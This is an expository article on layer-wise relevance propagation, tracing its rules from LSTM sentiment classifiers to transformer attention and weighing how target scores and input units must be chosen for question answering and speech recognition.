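# Extending Relevance Explanations from Sentiment Analysis to Question Answering and Speech Recognition

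## How relevance propagation explains a sentiment classifier

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It takes one number the network computed, such as a film review's score for the class "very positive", and divides it among the parts of the input, in this case the words. A word's share is positive if the word raised the score and negative if it lowered it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the parts are pixels. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended it to recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, and tried it on sentiment analysis, the task of telling how favourable a text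 is.

Other models do harder things than sort reviews, such as answering questions about a passage or turning recorded speech into text. Dividing up a score may also explain their outputs, but one would have to decide which score to divide, which parts to divide it among, and how to check the result. We start with sentiment because each of these choices is easy there.

### Dividing one score

A simple network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. If one input contributes 3 and the other contributes −1, the score is 2. This is the *target score*, the number to divide among the inputs. Each piece of input that gets a share is an *input unit*, and its share is its *relevance*. Here the relevances are the contributions themselves, 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

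A deep network stacks many such sums and applies a nonlinear function after most of them, so nobody can read the contributions off directly. LRP handles the sums one at a time, from the output backward. Suppose that neuron *j* computed the sum $z_j$, and that neuron *i* in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to it (its own value times the weight of the connection). Suppose also that *j* has already received relevance $R_j$ from above. Then *i* receives from *j* the amount

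$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot R_j$$

In the small network, this gives 3/2 × 2 = 3 and −1/2 × 2 = −1, as expected. If the same neuron were in the middle of a larger network and received a relevance of 0.5, its inputs would get 0.75 and −0.25. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it adds up the relevance it receives from each. The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the input.

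The nonlinear functions need no rule of their own because, as Bach and colleagues observed, the proportions in which a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs depend only on the sum inside the function. The function does determine the neuron's output, and therefore how much relevance the neuron receives from the neurons above it.

*Conservation* requires relevance to add up to the same total in every layer, so the relevance of the inputs must add up to the target score. Bach and colleagues built LRP on this requirement, but they also showed that many different distributions of relevance meet it. For example, dividing the score of 2 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions gives 1.5 to the first input and 0.5 to the second. The total is still 2, but the input that lowered the score now appears to have raised it.

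Proportional division has a defect of its own. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the shares explode. Contributions of 3 and −2.99 make a sum of 0.01; if that neuron has a relevance of 2 to pass on, its inputs get 600 and −598. The *epsilon rule* prevents this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

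$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \cdot R_j$$

With ε = 0.1, the two shares shrink to about 54.5 and −54.4. Their sum falls from 2 to 0.18 because the constant absorbs the rest. A small constant does almost no harm where nothing cancels. In the first example, with ε = 0.001, the inputs get 2.9985 and −0.9995.

Biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums, also absorb relevance. If 0.5 of the score of 2 comes from a bias and the inputs contribute 3 and −1.5, the relevance of the inputs totals only 1.5. Arras and colleagues included an option in their 2017 version of the rule to recover the missing 0.5 by spreading the bias evenly over the inputs, which here would give 3.25 and −1.25. The option is off by default, so in practice the relevances sum only approximately to the score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based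 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that the sum is exact only when all biases are zero, so setting them to zero is a useful way to test an implementation of the method.

Text requires one more step because a network represents each word as a vector, and LRP assigns a relevance to every number in it. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied LRP to a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup documents by topic, and added up the relevances in each word's vector to get one relevance per word. They also started from the raw class score rather than the probability computed from it. The sentiment work kept both conventions.

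### A rule for multiplied signals

The recurrent network in the 2017 experiment was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It carries a memory from word to word and uses gates to control it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current word and the network's previous state, that multiplies some other number. After word *t* the memory is

$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot g_t$$

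Here $g_t$ is the new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept. An output gate then scales what leaves the memory.

The 2015 rules cover neurons that compute some function of a sum, so the plus sign causes no trouble. The multiplications do, because a gated signal is a product. Arithmetic also doesn't suggest an obvious way to split credit between the inputs to a product. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with two inputs that both equal 1, so their product is 1. If both inputs start at 0, standard methods give each half the credit. If the first starts at 1 and the second at 0, the second gets all of it. Both splits are valid because they measure the change from different starting points.

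When a gate multiplies a signal, Arras and colleagues assign all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, if the gate is 0.25 and the signal is 4, their product is 1. If that product has received a relevance of 1, the signal gets 1 and the gate gets 0. The gate still influences the signal's relevance because it scales the product in the forward pass. With a gate of 0.5, the product would have been 2, so it would have contributed twice as much to the next sum and, other things being equal, the signal would have received twice the relevance.

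Two years later, in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical argument for the rule and named it "signal-take-all". They treated the relevance of the product as a constant times the gate times the signal, looked for the nearest point where this expression is zero, and asked which factor has to change to get there. A standard gate can approach zero but never reach it, so the nearest such point is where the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged. Because a factor that does not change receives no relevance, the signal receives all of it. The argument is exact only if the signal passes through a linear or rectifying function. It is an approximation for standard LSTMs, which use a curved function, the hyperbolic tangent.

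By definition, the rule gives words no relevance for setting an LSTM's gates, although this is part of how they influence the network. A word such as "but" might work mainly by lowering the forget gate, which erases what came before. LRP would then assign low relevance to the earlier words and give "but" none for erasing them. Any relevance "but" did receive would come from the content it added to the memory.

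*MambaLRP* (2024), which adapts LRP to a newer family of sequence models, instead gives half of a product's relevance to each factor. But the 2017 rule is still in use. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) calls it "widely adopted", and attention weights in transformers are usually treated as constants, which amounts to the same rule.

### The film-review experiment

Arras and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that other researchers had already trained and published. It consists of two LSTMs that process the sentence in opposite directions and combine their final states. Its training data came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews with human labels on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. On the 2,210 test sentences, the network chose the correct one of the five classes 46.3% of the time. On the task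 of classifying sentences as positive or negative, with neutral sentences excluded, it was correct 82.9% of the time.

Those were ordinary results for an LSTM. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026) lists 46.4% and 84.9% for an LSTM from 2015 and 55.5% and 93.1% for the transformer BERT-large in 2019, with only modest gains since. The 2017 explanations describe a model that got more than half of the five-way cases wrong. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model used, whether or not people find it sensible, so a faithful explanation of a poor classifier should sometimes look odd.

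For comparison, the team used sensitivity analysis, which squares the derivative of the score with respect to each input number. The result measures how strongly a tiny change in a word's vector would move the score. The squared values have no sign, so they can't show whether a word is evidence for or against a class. In the paper's heatmaps with "very negative" as the target, sensitivity analysis gave "thrilling" and "master" fairly high values, while LRP marked "thrilling" as evidence against the class and "waste", "horrible" and "disaster" as evidence for it.

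With the same target class, the negations "n't" and "not" received positive relevance before "worth", "funny" or "good", and negative relevance before "waste" or "horrible". A fixed list of good and bad words could not produce this pattern, because the same word counts for or against the class depending on what follows it. The pattern also differs somewhat from what a human annotator would mark. The network correctly classified "Don't waste your money" as damning, but the "n't" counted against that class. If the heatmap is right, the network treated the negation as softening "waste".

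The paper displays 21 sentences, but a reader cannot tell from these how typical they are. The paper also ranks every word in the test set by its relevance to "very positive". The top ten under LRP included "funnier", "charm", "polished" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen". The bottom ten included "wrong", "forgettable" and "n't". The top ten under sensitivity analysis for the same class included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

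The team also tested whether the explanations matched the model, not just whether they looked right to people. It used a *deletion test*, which removes input units in order of relevance and measures how fast the output changes. The team kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and computed relevances once for each sentence, with the true class as the target. It then deleted up to five words by setting their vectors to zero and had the network classify the sentence again. For sentences the network had classified correctly, the team deleted the most relevant words first, which should make accuracy fall quickly if the explanation is good. For sentences the network had got wrong, it deleted the words with the lowest relevance first. Those words supposedly counted against the true class, so deleting them should raise accuracy.

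LRP produced the steepest fall and the steepest rise, ahead of sensitivity analysis and of random deletion averaged over ten runs. On the wrongly classified sentences, sensitivity analysis did worse than random. But it could hardly have done well there, because its scores have no signs, so the words it ranks lowest are unimportant ones rather than opposing ones. Random deletion is also a weak baseline. When the 2019 chapter added stronger ones, plain removal of single words did about as well as LRP. The 2017 result supports only the conclusion that LRP found words that mattered to this network, with roughly the right signs.

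The team also tested the version of LRP that closes the bias leak and conserves relevance exactly. It performed slightly worse than the default, so conserving relevance exactly does not guarantee a more faithful explanation.

Finally, Arras and colleagues examined where in a sentence the relevance falls, using the 1,104 sentences of 19 words or more. For every class except neutral, most of it fell in the second half. They suggested that reviewers tend to save their verdict for the end. An LSTM's tendency to favour whatever it processed last could not easily explain the pattern, because one of the two LSTMs finishes at the beginning of the sentence. For the neutral class, the relevance was concentrated at the last steps of each LSTM, which made the distribution nearly symmetrical.

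### Why sentiment was convenient

The paper ends by proposing to extend the method to character-level models, gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and extractive summarization, in which a model picks out the sentences that best represent a document. It adds that the method might be useful outside language, wherever people use recurrent networks, but mentions neither question answering nor speech recognition. Extending the method to GRUs was simple because a GRU is also made of weighted sums and gates, and the 2026 work on temporal graph networks applies the gate rule to one. Question answering and speech recognition require more than a rule for a new kind of network, because they raise several problems that don't arise in sentiment analysis.

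The sentiment classifier has five fixed classes and gives each sentence one score per class. Someone who wants an explanation picks a class, and its score becomes the target score that relevance propagation divides among the words. The team still had to choose which class to explain, and always chose the true class rather than the one the network predicted, but there were only five options and each had a plain meaning.

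The input units, words, were also ready-made. Each word has one vector and one place in the sentence, and people know what it means, so they can read a heatmap over words without help. Half of the test sentences had fewer than 19 words, so a reader could take in a whole heatmap at a glance, and deleting five words removed a large part of the evidence.

Short inputs also avoid a problem that Arras and colleagues analyzed in 2019. In a simplified LSTM, the relevance passed back to an earlier word is multiplied by the forget gate's value at every step. If that value is 0.9, a word 20 steps back keeps about 12% of the relevance it would otherwise receive, and an input 200 steps back keeps less than a billionth. The network's own memory of the input fades at the same rate, so this shrinkage is not an error in the method. However, relevance can reach distant inputs only where the gates stay very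 close to one.

Finally, a person can still read a review with a few words missing, and a classifier can still score it. The 2019 chapter reports that removing words and closing the gap gave results similar to zeroing their vectors, although removal sometimes broke the grammar. It is much less clear what it would mean to delete a fortieth of a second from a recording, or a name from a passage when that name is the answer.

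### The two other tasks

In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage, and the answer is a stretch of that passage. The standard dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes one probability that the answer starts there and another that it ends there, as *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026) describes for current transformers. Given the passage "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" and the question of how long the work took, a correct model puts the start at "eight" and the end at "years". Each answer therefore has two scores, and longer passages have more candidate positions for both the start and the end.

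In generated question answering, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Yue (2025), in *A Survey of Large Language Model Agents for Question Answering*, expresses the probability of the answer as the product of each token's probability given the question, the passage and the preceding tokens. Each token has its own score, and the answer need not occur in the passage. *SAGE-QA* (2026) gives an example about the travelling salesman problem, in which a generated answer is correct and rests on the passage but scores zero for exact match because its wording differs from that of the reference answers. Generative models also have no built-in way to point to part of their input, as Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) observe in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, so a user cannot tell from the output alone where in the passage the answer came from.

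Speech recognizers take in audio as a long series of short slices called frames, and one common design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), labels every frame. At each frame, the network assigns a probability to every symbol and to a "blank" that stands for no new symbol. Merging repeats and then dropping blanks turns the labels into a transcript, so several labelings can produce the same text. Over three frames, the word "hi" can be labeled h-h-i, h-i-i, h-i-blank, h-blank-i or blank-h-i, and CTC scores the transcript by adding the probabilities of all five. A sentence spread over hundreds of frames has an enormous number of labelings, but an efficient algorithm can still compute the sum. The training data doesn't need to mark when each sound occurs. The CTC models in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers more than 1,600 languages, use just a single linear layer on top of a speech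 encoder, the network that turns audio into vectors.

The other common design is the encoder-decoder, of which OpenAI's Whisper is the best-known example. An encoder processes up to 30 seconds of audio, and a decoder then produces the transcript token by token, each one depending on the audio and the text so far. This makes it more like generated question answering than like CTC. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the designs by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In its March 2026 figures, the open system with the lowest average error on short English recordings, at 5.42%, uses a token-by-token decoder. The best CTC system has an error rate of 7.40%, about the same as Whisper Large v3 at 7.44%, but transcribes nearly 19 times as fast as Whisper. Of the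 78 entries in the leaderboard's count of open architectures, 26 use CTC and 44 use a token-by-token decoder, which in 12 cases is a large language model.

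## The view that new rules for each operation are enough

The simplest argument for extending LRP to other tasks is that its rules apply to operations, such as weighted sums and products, rather than to tasks such as sentiment analysis. A weighted sum works the same way in a network that classifies reviews as in one that finds answers or transcribes speech. If every operation in a model has a suitable rule, LRP can trace relevance from any output number back to the input. A new task would then require nothing new unless its models contain a new operation.

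Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, make this case for transformers, the architecture of most current language models. They call "the customization of propagation rules to accommodate novel operations" a major advantage of LRP, and argue that earlier attempts on transformers fell short because they reused standard rules for operations that those rules do not fit. Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, extend the argument to all architectures. They argue that once each basic operation has a rule, LRP supports every model built from those operations. They describe their software, DynamicLRP, as the first "truly model-agnostic LRP solution". Both papers apply their rules to sentiment analysis, next-word prediction and question answering, but neither offers a theory about tasks.

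### Attention

An LSTM combines words through its memory, and a transformer combines them through attention. For each token, the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key. Each result, after scaling, is a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

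$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The output is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. The queries and keys determine these weights, and so how much each token contributes to the output.

Suppose that a token attends to two others with logits of ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 2 and −2, the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. Suppose this output has a relevance of 1. Both factors in each product depend on the input, so we have to decide how to divide the credit between the weight and the value, as with the gates in the LSTM.

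### Two ways to divide the credit

In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which holds the attention weights fixed so that the output is an ordinary weighted sum of the values. In the example, the first value gets a relevance of 1.5 and the second gets −0.5. The weights get no relevance, so none reaches the queries or keys. This is the signal-take-all rule with the attention weight as the gate. The approach remains in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that DAVE, a method from the same year, also sends relevance through the values only.

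AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could rise from zero to their actual sizes. The product stays at zero until the second factor rises, so each factor gets all the credit in one order and none in the other. In the example, the values get 0.75 and −0.25, and so do the weights.

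The weights' share, 0.5 in total, must then pass through the softmax to the logits. AttnLRP's rule for this step is

$$R_{x_i} = x_i \left( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \right)$$

where $R_{s_i}$ is the relevance of weight *i* and $R_{x_i}$ is the relevance of its logit. The first logit gets ln 3 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5), or about 0.412. The second gets nothing because it is zero. The first logit earns its share in two equal parts, since a higher first logit puts more weight on the value 2 and less on the value −2.

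Each logit is itself a product of a query and a key, so AttnLRP splits its relevance in half again. The full accounts of the two methods are as follows:

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| First value | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Second value | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Query | 0 | 0.206 |
| First key | 0 | 0.206 |
| Second key | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.912 |

### Where conservation slips

The missing 0.088 is lost in the softmax. AttnLRP's rule replaces the softmax curve with its tangent line at the current logits. This line usually has a constant term, which absorbs relevance as a bias does. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that the softmax itself contains something like a bias. When both logits are zero, it still outputs two weights of 0.5, which can hardly be attributed to the logits.

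Earlier methods made the softmax conserve relevance, either by spreading the constant term evenly over the logits or by passing each weight's relevance directly to its logit. Both can give relevance to a logit of zero, which causes numerical problems when that relevance is propagated one step further back. In the example, passing relevance directly would give the second logit −0.25. If that logit is zero because contributions of 1 and −1 cancel, the epsilon rule with ε = 0.000001 assigns those contributions relevances of −250,000 and 250,000. Achtibat and colleagues show the effect on a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the relevances lay between −4 and 4. With the two conserving rules, they reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

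The leak in AttnLRP is not always small. If both values in the example are 2, the output is 2 whatever the weights are. AttnLRP still assigns half of this output to the weights, and the softmax rule then passes none of that half on to the logits. The logits should receive nothing, because the weights made no difference, but the values get only half the credit for an output that depended on them alone. With values of 2 and −4, the total instead grows from 0.25 at the weights to 0.62 at the logits.

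The rule can also move credit from one key to another when the attention weights stay the same. A softmax depends only on the differences between its logits, so logits of 0 and −ln 3 give the same weights as ln 3 and 0. But with logits of 0 and −ln 3, the rule assigns 0.412 to the second key and nothing to the first. Such rules have this problem more generally because their results depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

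Transformers also normalize their vectors by dividing each number by a measure of the vector's overall size. A linear approximation at the current values would be useless here, because its constant term would absorb nearly all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues therefore follow CP-LRP in treating the divisor as fixed, which lets relevance pass through unchanged. They justify this by expanding the function around zero, where normalization outputs zero and the softmax does not. But the divisor depends on the input, just as an attention weight does. AttnLRP assigns relevance to attention weights but not to the divisor, so choosing rules takes some judgment even within a single method.

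### Questions as gates

The choice between the two attention rules may matter more in question answering than in sentiment analysis. For the passage about the bridge, the answer is "eight years" if the question is how long the work took, and "1932" if the question is when the bridge opened. A model could handle both questions by keeping roughly the same values for the passage tokens and changing the attention weights. The question would then control which part of the passage gets attention, much as a gate controls a signal.

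In such a model, CP-LRP would assign relevance to the values at "eight" and "years" but assign none to "how long" for directing attention there. AttnLRP would send some relevance back through the queries and keys. CP-LRP may therefore understate the role of the question.

This argument follows from the rules, and no experiment described here isolates the effect. Question tokens also have values, so an early layer may copy information from "how long" into the vectors of other tokens, and either method can pass relevance back along that route. CP-LRP misses relevance only where a later layer uses the copied information to form queries or keys. The amount it misses depends on how much a particular model uses information from the question through queries and keys rather than through values.

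The available tests mostly favour AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test that replaces tokens with a baseline value, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. They scored each method by the area between the two curves, where a larger area indicates a better ranking. For Llama 2-7B on film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50 and CP-LRP 1.72. On next-word prediction with Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85, behind a method that combines attention weights with gradients, which scored 9.79.

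AttnLRP also outperformed CP-LRP on SQuAD questions, narrowly for Flan-T5 and by a wide margin for Mixtral 8x7B, which routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The routing adds more softmaxes and products, so one would expect a wide margin if suitable rules for those operations matter. In the Everest example, which is only one heatmap, AttnLRP highlighted the correct token most strongly, while CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the marker that opens the text.

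The results for image models give less support to the idea that attention was the main obstacle. On a vision transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule on its weighted sums. It scored 6.06 with the *gamma rule*, which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. If the inputs are positive and γ is 1, contributions of 3 and −1 count as 6 and −1, so a relevance of 2 splits into 2.4 and −0.4 instead of 3 and −1. AttnLRP, also with the gamma rule, scored 6.19. Changing the rule for plain weighted sums, which LRP had covered since 2015, therefore raised the score far more than adding the new rules for attention.

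Another argument for LRP is that it takes less computation on long passages than removing tokens one at a time. With a common memory-saving technique, AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass however long the text is, while removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass per token.

### From modules to tensor operations

Even when every operation has a rule, someone has to program the rules into each model. AttnLRP's software attaches them to modules, the ready-made blocks that programmers use to build a network, such as linear layers or normalization layers. Lee and colleagues object that the number of module types is unlimited. They note that the software supported only a few model families at the time, and that moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 required manual changes.

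Some new models take much more work than others. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's transformer rules to language models that also accept other kinds of input. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) explains a weather model with an operation that shifts the contents of a grid and wraps them around its edges. Ordinary gradients pass through the shift correctly, but LRP needed an explicit reverse mapping to put the relevance back in the right place on the map.

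DynamicLRP attaches its rules to tensor operations instead. A tensor is an array of numbers, and operations such as addition and matrix multiplication are the small steps inside every module. PyTorch, the programming library that DynamicLRP uses, already records these steps as a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and follows the graph from the output to the input, processing each step only after that step has received all of its relevance.

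The main obstacle is that PyTorch keeps only the numbers it needs for gradients. For the addition *c* = *a* + *b*, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch discards *a* and *b*, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of *c* between them. DynamicLRP solves this with a placeholder called a *promise*. Suppose *a* came from transposing a tensor that PyTorch did keep. DynamicLRP leaves a promise at the addition and continues down the graph until it finds the stored tensor. It then repeats the transposition to recover *a*, recovers *b* in a similar way, and divides the relevance. Finally, it carries each share down through the steps it passed during the search.

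Skip connections, which carry a vector around a block and add it back afterward, can stall this procedure because one branch may need a result that depends on the other. When this happens, DynamicLRP departs from its usual order and lets the promises continue until they reach stored values.

Other tools also remove the need to write a separate backward procedure for every module. In their 2025 comparison of decomposition methods, Arras and colleagues proved that CP-LRP and AttnLRP both amount to multiplying each input by a modified gradient. To get AttnLRP's equal split, for example, a programmer writes a product as the sum of two halves and tells PyTorch to ignore one half when it computes gradients, which halves the gradient without changing the output. On BERT-base and Llama-3.2-1B, this approach ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AttnLRP's own software. *autoLRP* (Alasad, 2026) offers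 another tool, which works on PyTorch's graph and raises an error if any step lacks a rule.

Lee and colleagues tested DynamicLRP on 15 text, image and audio models, including Mamba, which uses a different design from transformers. With no model-specific code, it had rules for 31,464 of the 31,465 steps in the models' computation graphs. It covered all 2,729 steps in whisper-small, a small version of the Whisper speech recognizer, and 2,021 of 2,022 in a version of wav2vec2, a speech encoder. Although the one missing step is in a speech model, the overall result supports the transfer view, because nobody had to invent a special form of LRP to propagate relevance through a speech network.

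Having a rule for every operation lets the method run, but it doesn't ensure that the explanations are right. For example, DynamicLRP's rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. This conserves the total and keeps the denominator from cancelling to zero, but it hides when a term lowered the sum. Addition is common in transformers, which use it at every skip connection.

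Lee and colleagues tested the quality of the explanations on images and text but not on speech. On Llama-3.2-1B, DynamicLRP scored 3.18 for film reviews and 2.59 for next-word prediction, while AttnLRP's specialized software scored 3.73 and 3.16. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to DynamicLRP's tendency to spread relevance over more tokens, which lowers its score in tests based on rankings. DynamicLRP did better than the specialized software on extractive question answering, which used a different test.

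The team also varied the gamma rule's setting, using γ = 1 for reviews and next-word prediction but γ = 0.001 for question answering, which is almost the same as not using the rule. The models differed too, so the task may not be the reason. Still, even when the software runs on any model, users have to choose a setting, and the vision results show how much that choice can matter.

### Relevance for word order

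Even with a rule for every operation, an explanation may leave out part of the input. Attention alone ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to this information. Their own method treats each input unit as a token paired with its position.

Some models add a position vector to each word's vector before the first layer. The usual rule for sums then divides relevance between the two in proportion to what each contributes. If the word contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 4 splits into 3 and 1. A heatmap that shows only the word's share omits a quarter of the total, which is why Bakish and colleagues say that ignoring position violates conservation.

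Llama and many other recent models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half of the relevance that reaches each rotated query and key. Their method needs a rule like AttnLRP's because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to the queries and keys.

They compared the combined method with AttnLRP by adding or pruning tokens in order of relevance. One measure was the area under the model's activation curve, where higher is better, and another was the error in its output, where lower is better. In the tests that added tokens, the results were:

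| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Activation | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | Error | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | Activation | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | Error | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, next-word prediction | Activation | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| | Error | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

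The combined method brings modest gains. Surprisingly, the relevance in the "position only" column, which ignored the word vectors entirely, did about as well as AttnLRP, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because it comes from queries and keys, whose relevance reflects which tokens the model matched with one another as well as their positions.

The gains also depend on keeping a separate position score for each layer and adding up only the positive ones. Without this step, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for the film reviews. However, dropping the negative scores means the final heatmap can no longer show that a word counted against the output. In sentiment analysis, that ability was one of LRP's advantages over sensitivity analysis.

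### The same rules on six language models

The 2025 comparison by Arras and colleagues most directly tests whether one set of rules suits different models. They used about 29,000 samples of natural text in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The verb's subject determines the correct form, so a good explanation should point to the subject. They scored only samples that the model answered correctly.

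The comparison included CP-LRP, which they call simply LRP, and AttnLRP. It also included ALTI-Logit, a method that likewise holds attention weights fixed but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers between attention steps. The table gives the share of samples in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens:

| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
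|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit has no results for BERT because it would have needed a substantial redesign to handle BERT's layout. Both versions of LRP ran on all three model families, which counts in LRP's favour.

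The rankings fit less well with the view that new rules are enough. AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama, but on GPT-2 it did worse than CP-LRP, the older rule that holds attention fixed. Both model families use attention, and the two methods differ only in how they treat products and the softmax. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Until someone does, people with a new model can't tell from its list of operations which rule will work better, so they would have to test both.

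The benchmark measures agreement with grammar, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A model might reach the right verb through another cue, such as a second noun with the same grammatical number, and a faithful explanation would then score lower for showing that cue. This problem makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but it does not obviously explain why the ranking of the two rules reverses between GPT-2 and Llama.

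The propagation rules also did not determine which score Arras and colleagues should explain. They chose the model's raw score for the verb form it preferred minus its score for the other form. The same rules would have worked on either score alone, but the difference cancels whatever raises both scores equally, so explaining it shows why the model chose one form over the other.

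## The view that the score and the input units must be redefined

On a second view, the main obstacle to extending LRP is defining the score and the input units, and missing propagation rules are a smaller one. The verb-agreement test had an obvious alternative to compare against, because a verb is either singular or plural. An answer has no single opposite, a transcript usually has no single output neuron, and the words in a recording must be located before they can serve as input units.

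LRP can divide any score among any set of inputs, so its result can be exact without explaining what someone wants to know. The evidence for this view comes from several tasks, and much of it involves other explanation methods, which also need a target score and a set of input units.

### Which score explains an answer

Take again the question of how long work on the bridge took, with the answer "eight years". At least four numbers could serve as the target score:

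| Target score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Start logit | Why would an answer begin at "eight"? |
| Start logit plus end logit | Why does the span "eight years" score highly? |
| Summed log-probability of the generated tokens | Why was this exact wording likely? |
| Score of the answer minus score of a rival | Why this answer and not that one? |

The start logit, the raw score behind the start probability, is the easiest to use because it is a single output of the network, like a class score. But it doesn't reflect where the answer ends, so it is the same for "eight years" and "eight years of work".

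Adding the end logit to the start logit gives a score that covers the whole span. Once the network has processed an input, each neuron passes down fixed fractions of whatever relevance it receives, so the heatmap for the sum is exactly the sum of the two heatmaps. Opposite relevances can therefore cancel. If "after" gets a relevance of 2 for the start and −2 for the end, its total is zero, although it mattered to both. When Lee and colleagues tested DynamicLRP on SQuAD questions, they checked the two most relevant tokens because these models produce "only two primary signals" for a span of any length, one for the start and one for the end.

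A single logit also includes an amount that doesn't affect the model's choice. Adding 100 to every start logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but LRP would have another 100 to distribute as relevance.

Probabilities avoid that problem, and the log-probabilities of the generated tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. If a model gives "eight" a probability of 0.9 and "years" a probability of 0.8, the sum is −0.105 − 0.223, or about −0.329. But this score approaches zero as the model becomes more certain, which leaves less to divide among the inputs. If both probabilities were 0.99, the total would be only about −0.02. The score also depends on the wording, so "Eight years" and "It took eight years" have different log-probabilities even though they are the same answer.

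As in the verb test, subtracting a rival's logit removes the contributions that the two answers share. Suppose the start logits are 7 for "eight" and 5 for "1932", with "bridge" contributing 4 to each and "long" in the question contributing 3 to the first and 1 to the second. A heatmap of the 7 would highlight "bridge", while a heatmap of the difference, 2, would assign all the relevance to "long". The difference is also the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so the model's probability for "eight" as the start is e², or about 7.4, times its probability for "1932". Adding 100 to every logit does not change the difference.

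Explaining the contrast between two classes takes almost no change to LRP. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) points out that when a classifier's last layer is linear, this contrast is a single direction, found by subtracting one class's row of weights from the other's. One can add an output neuron with the resulting weights and start LRP's backward pass there.

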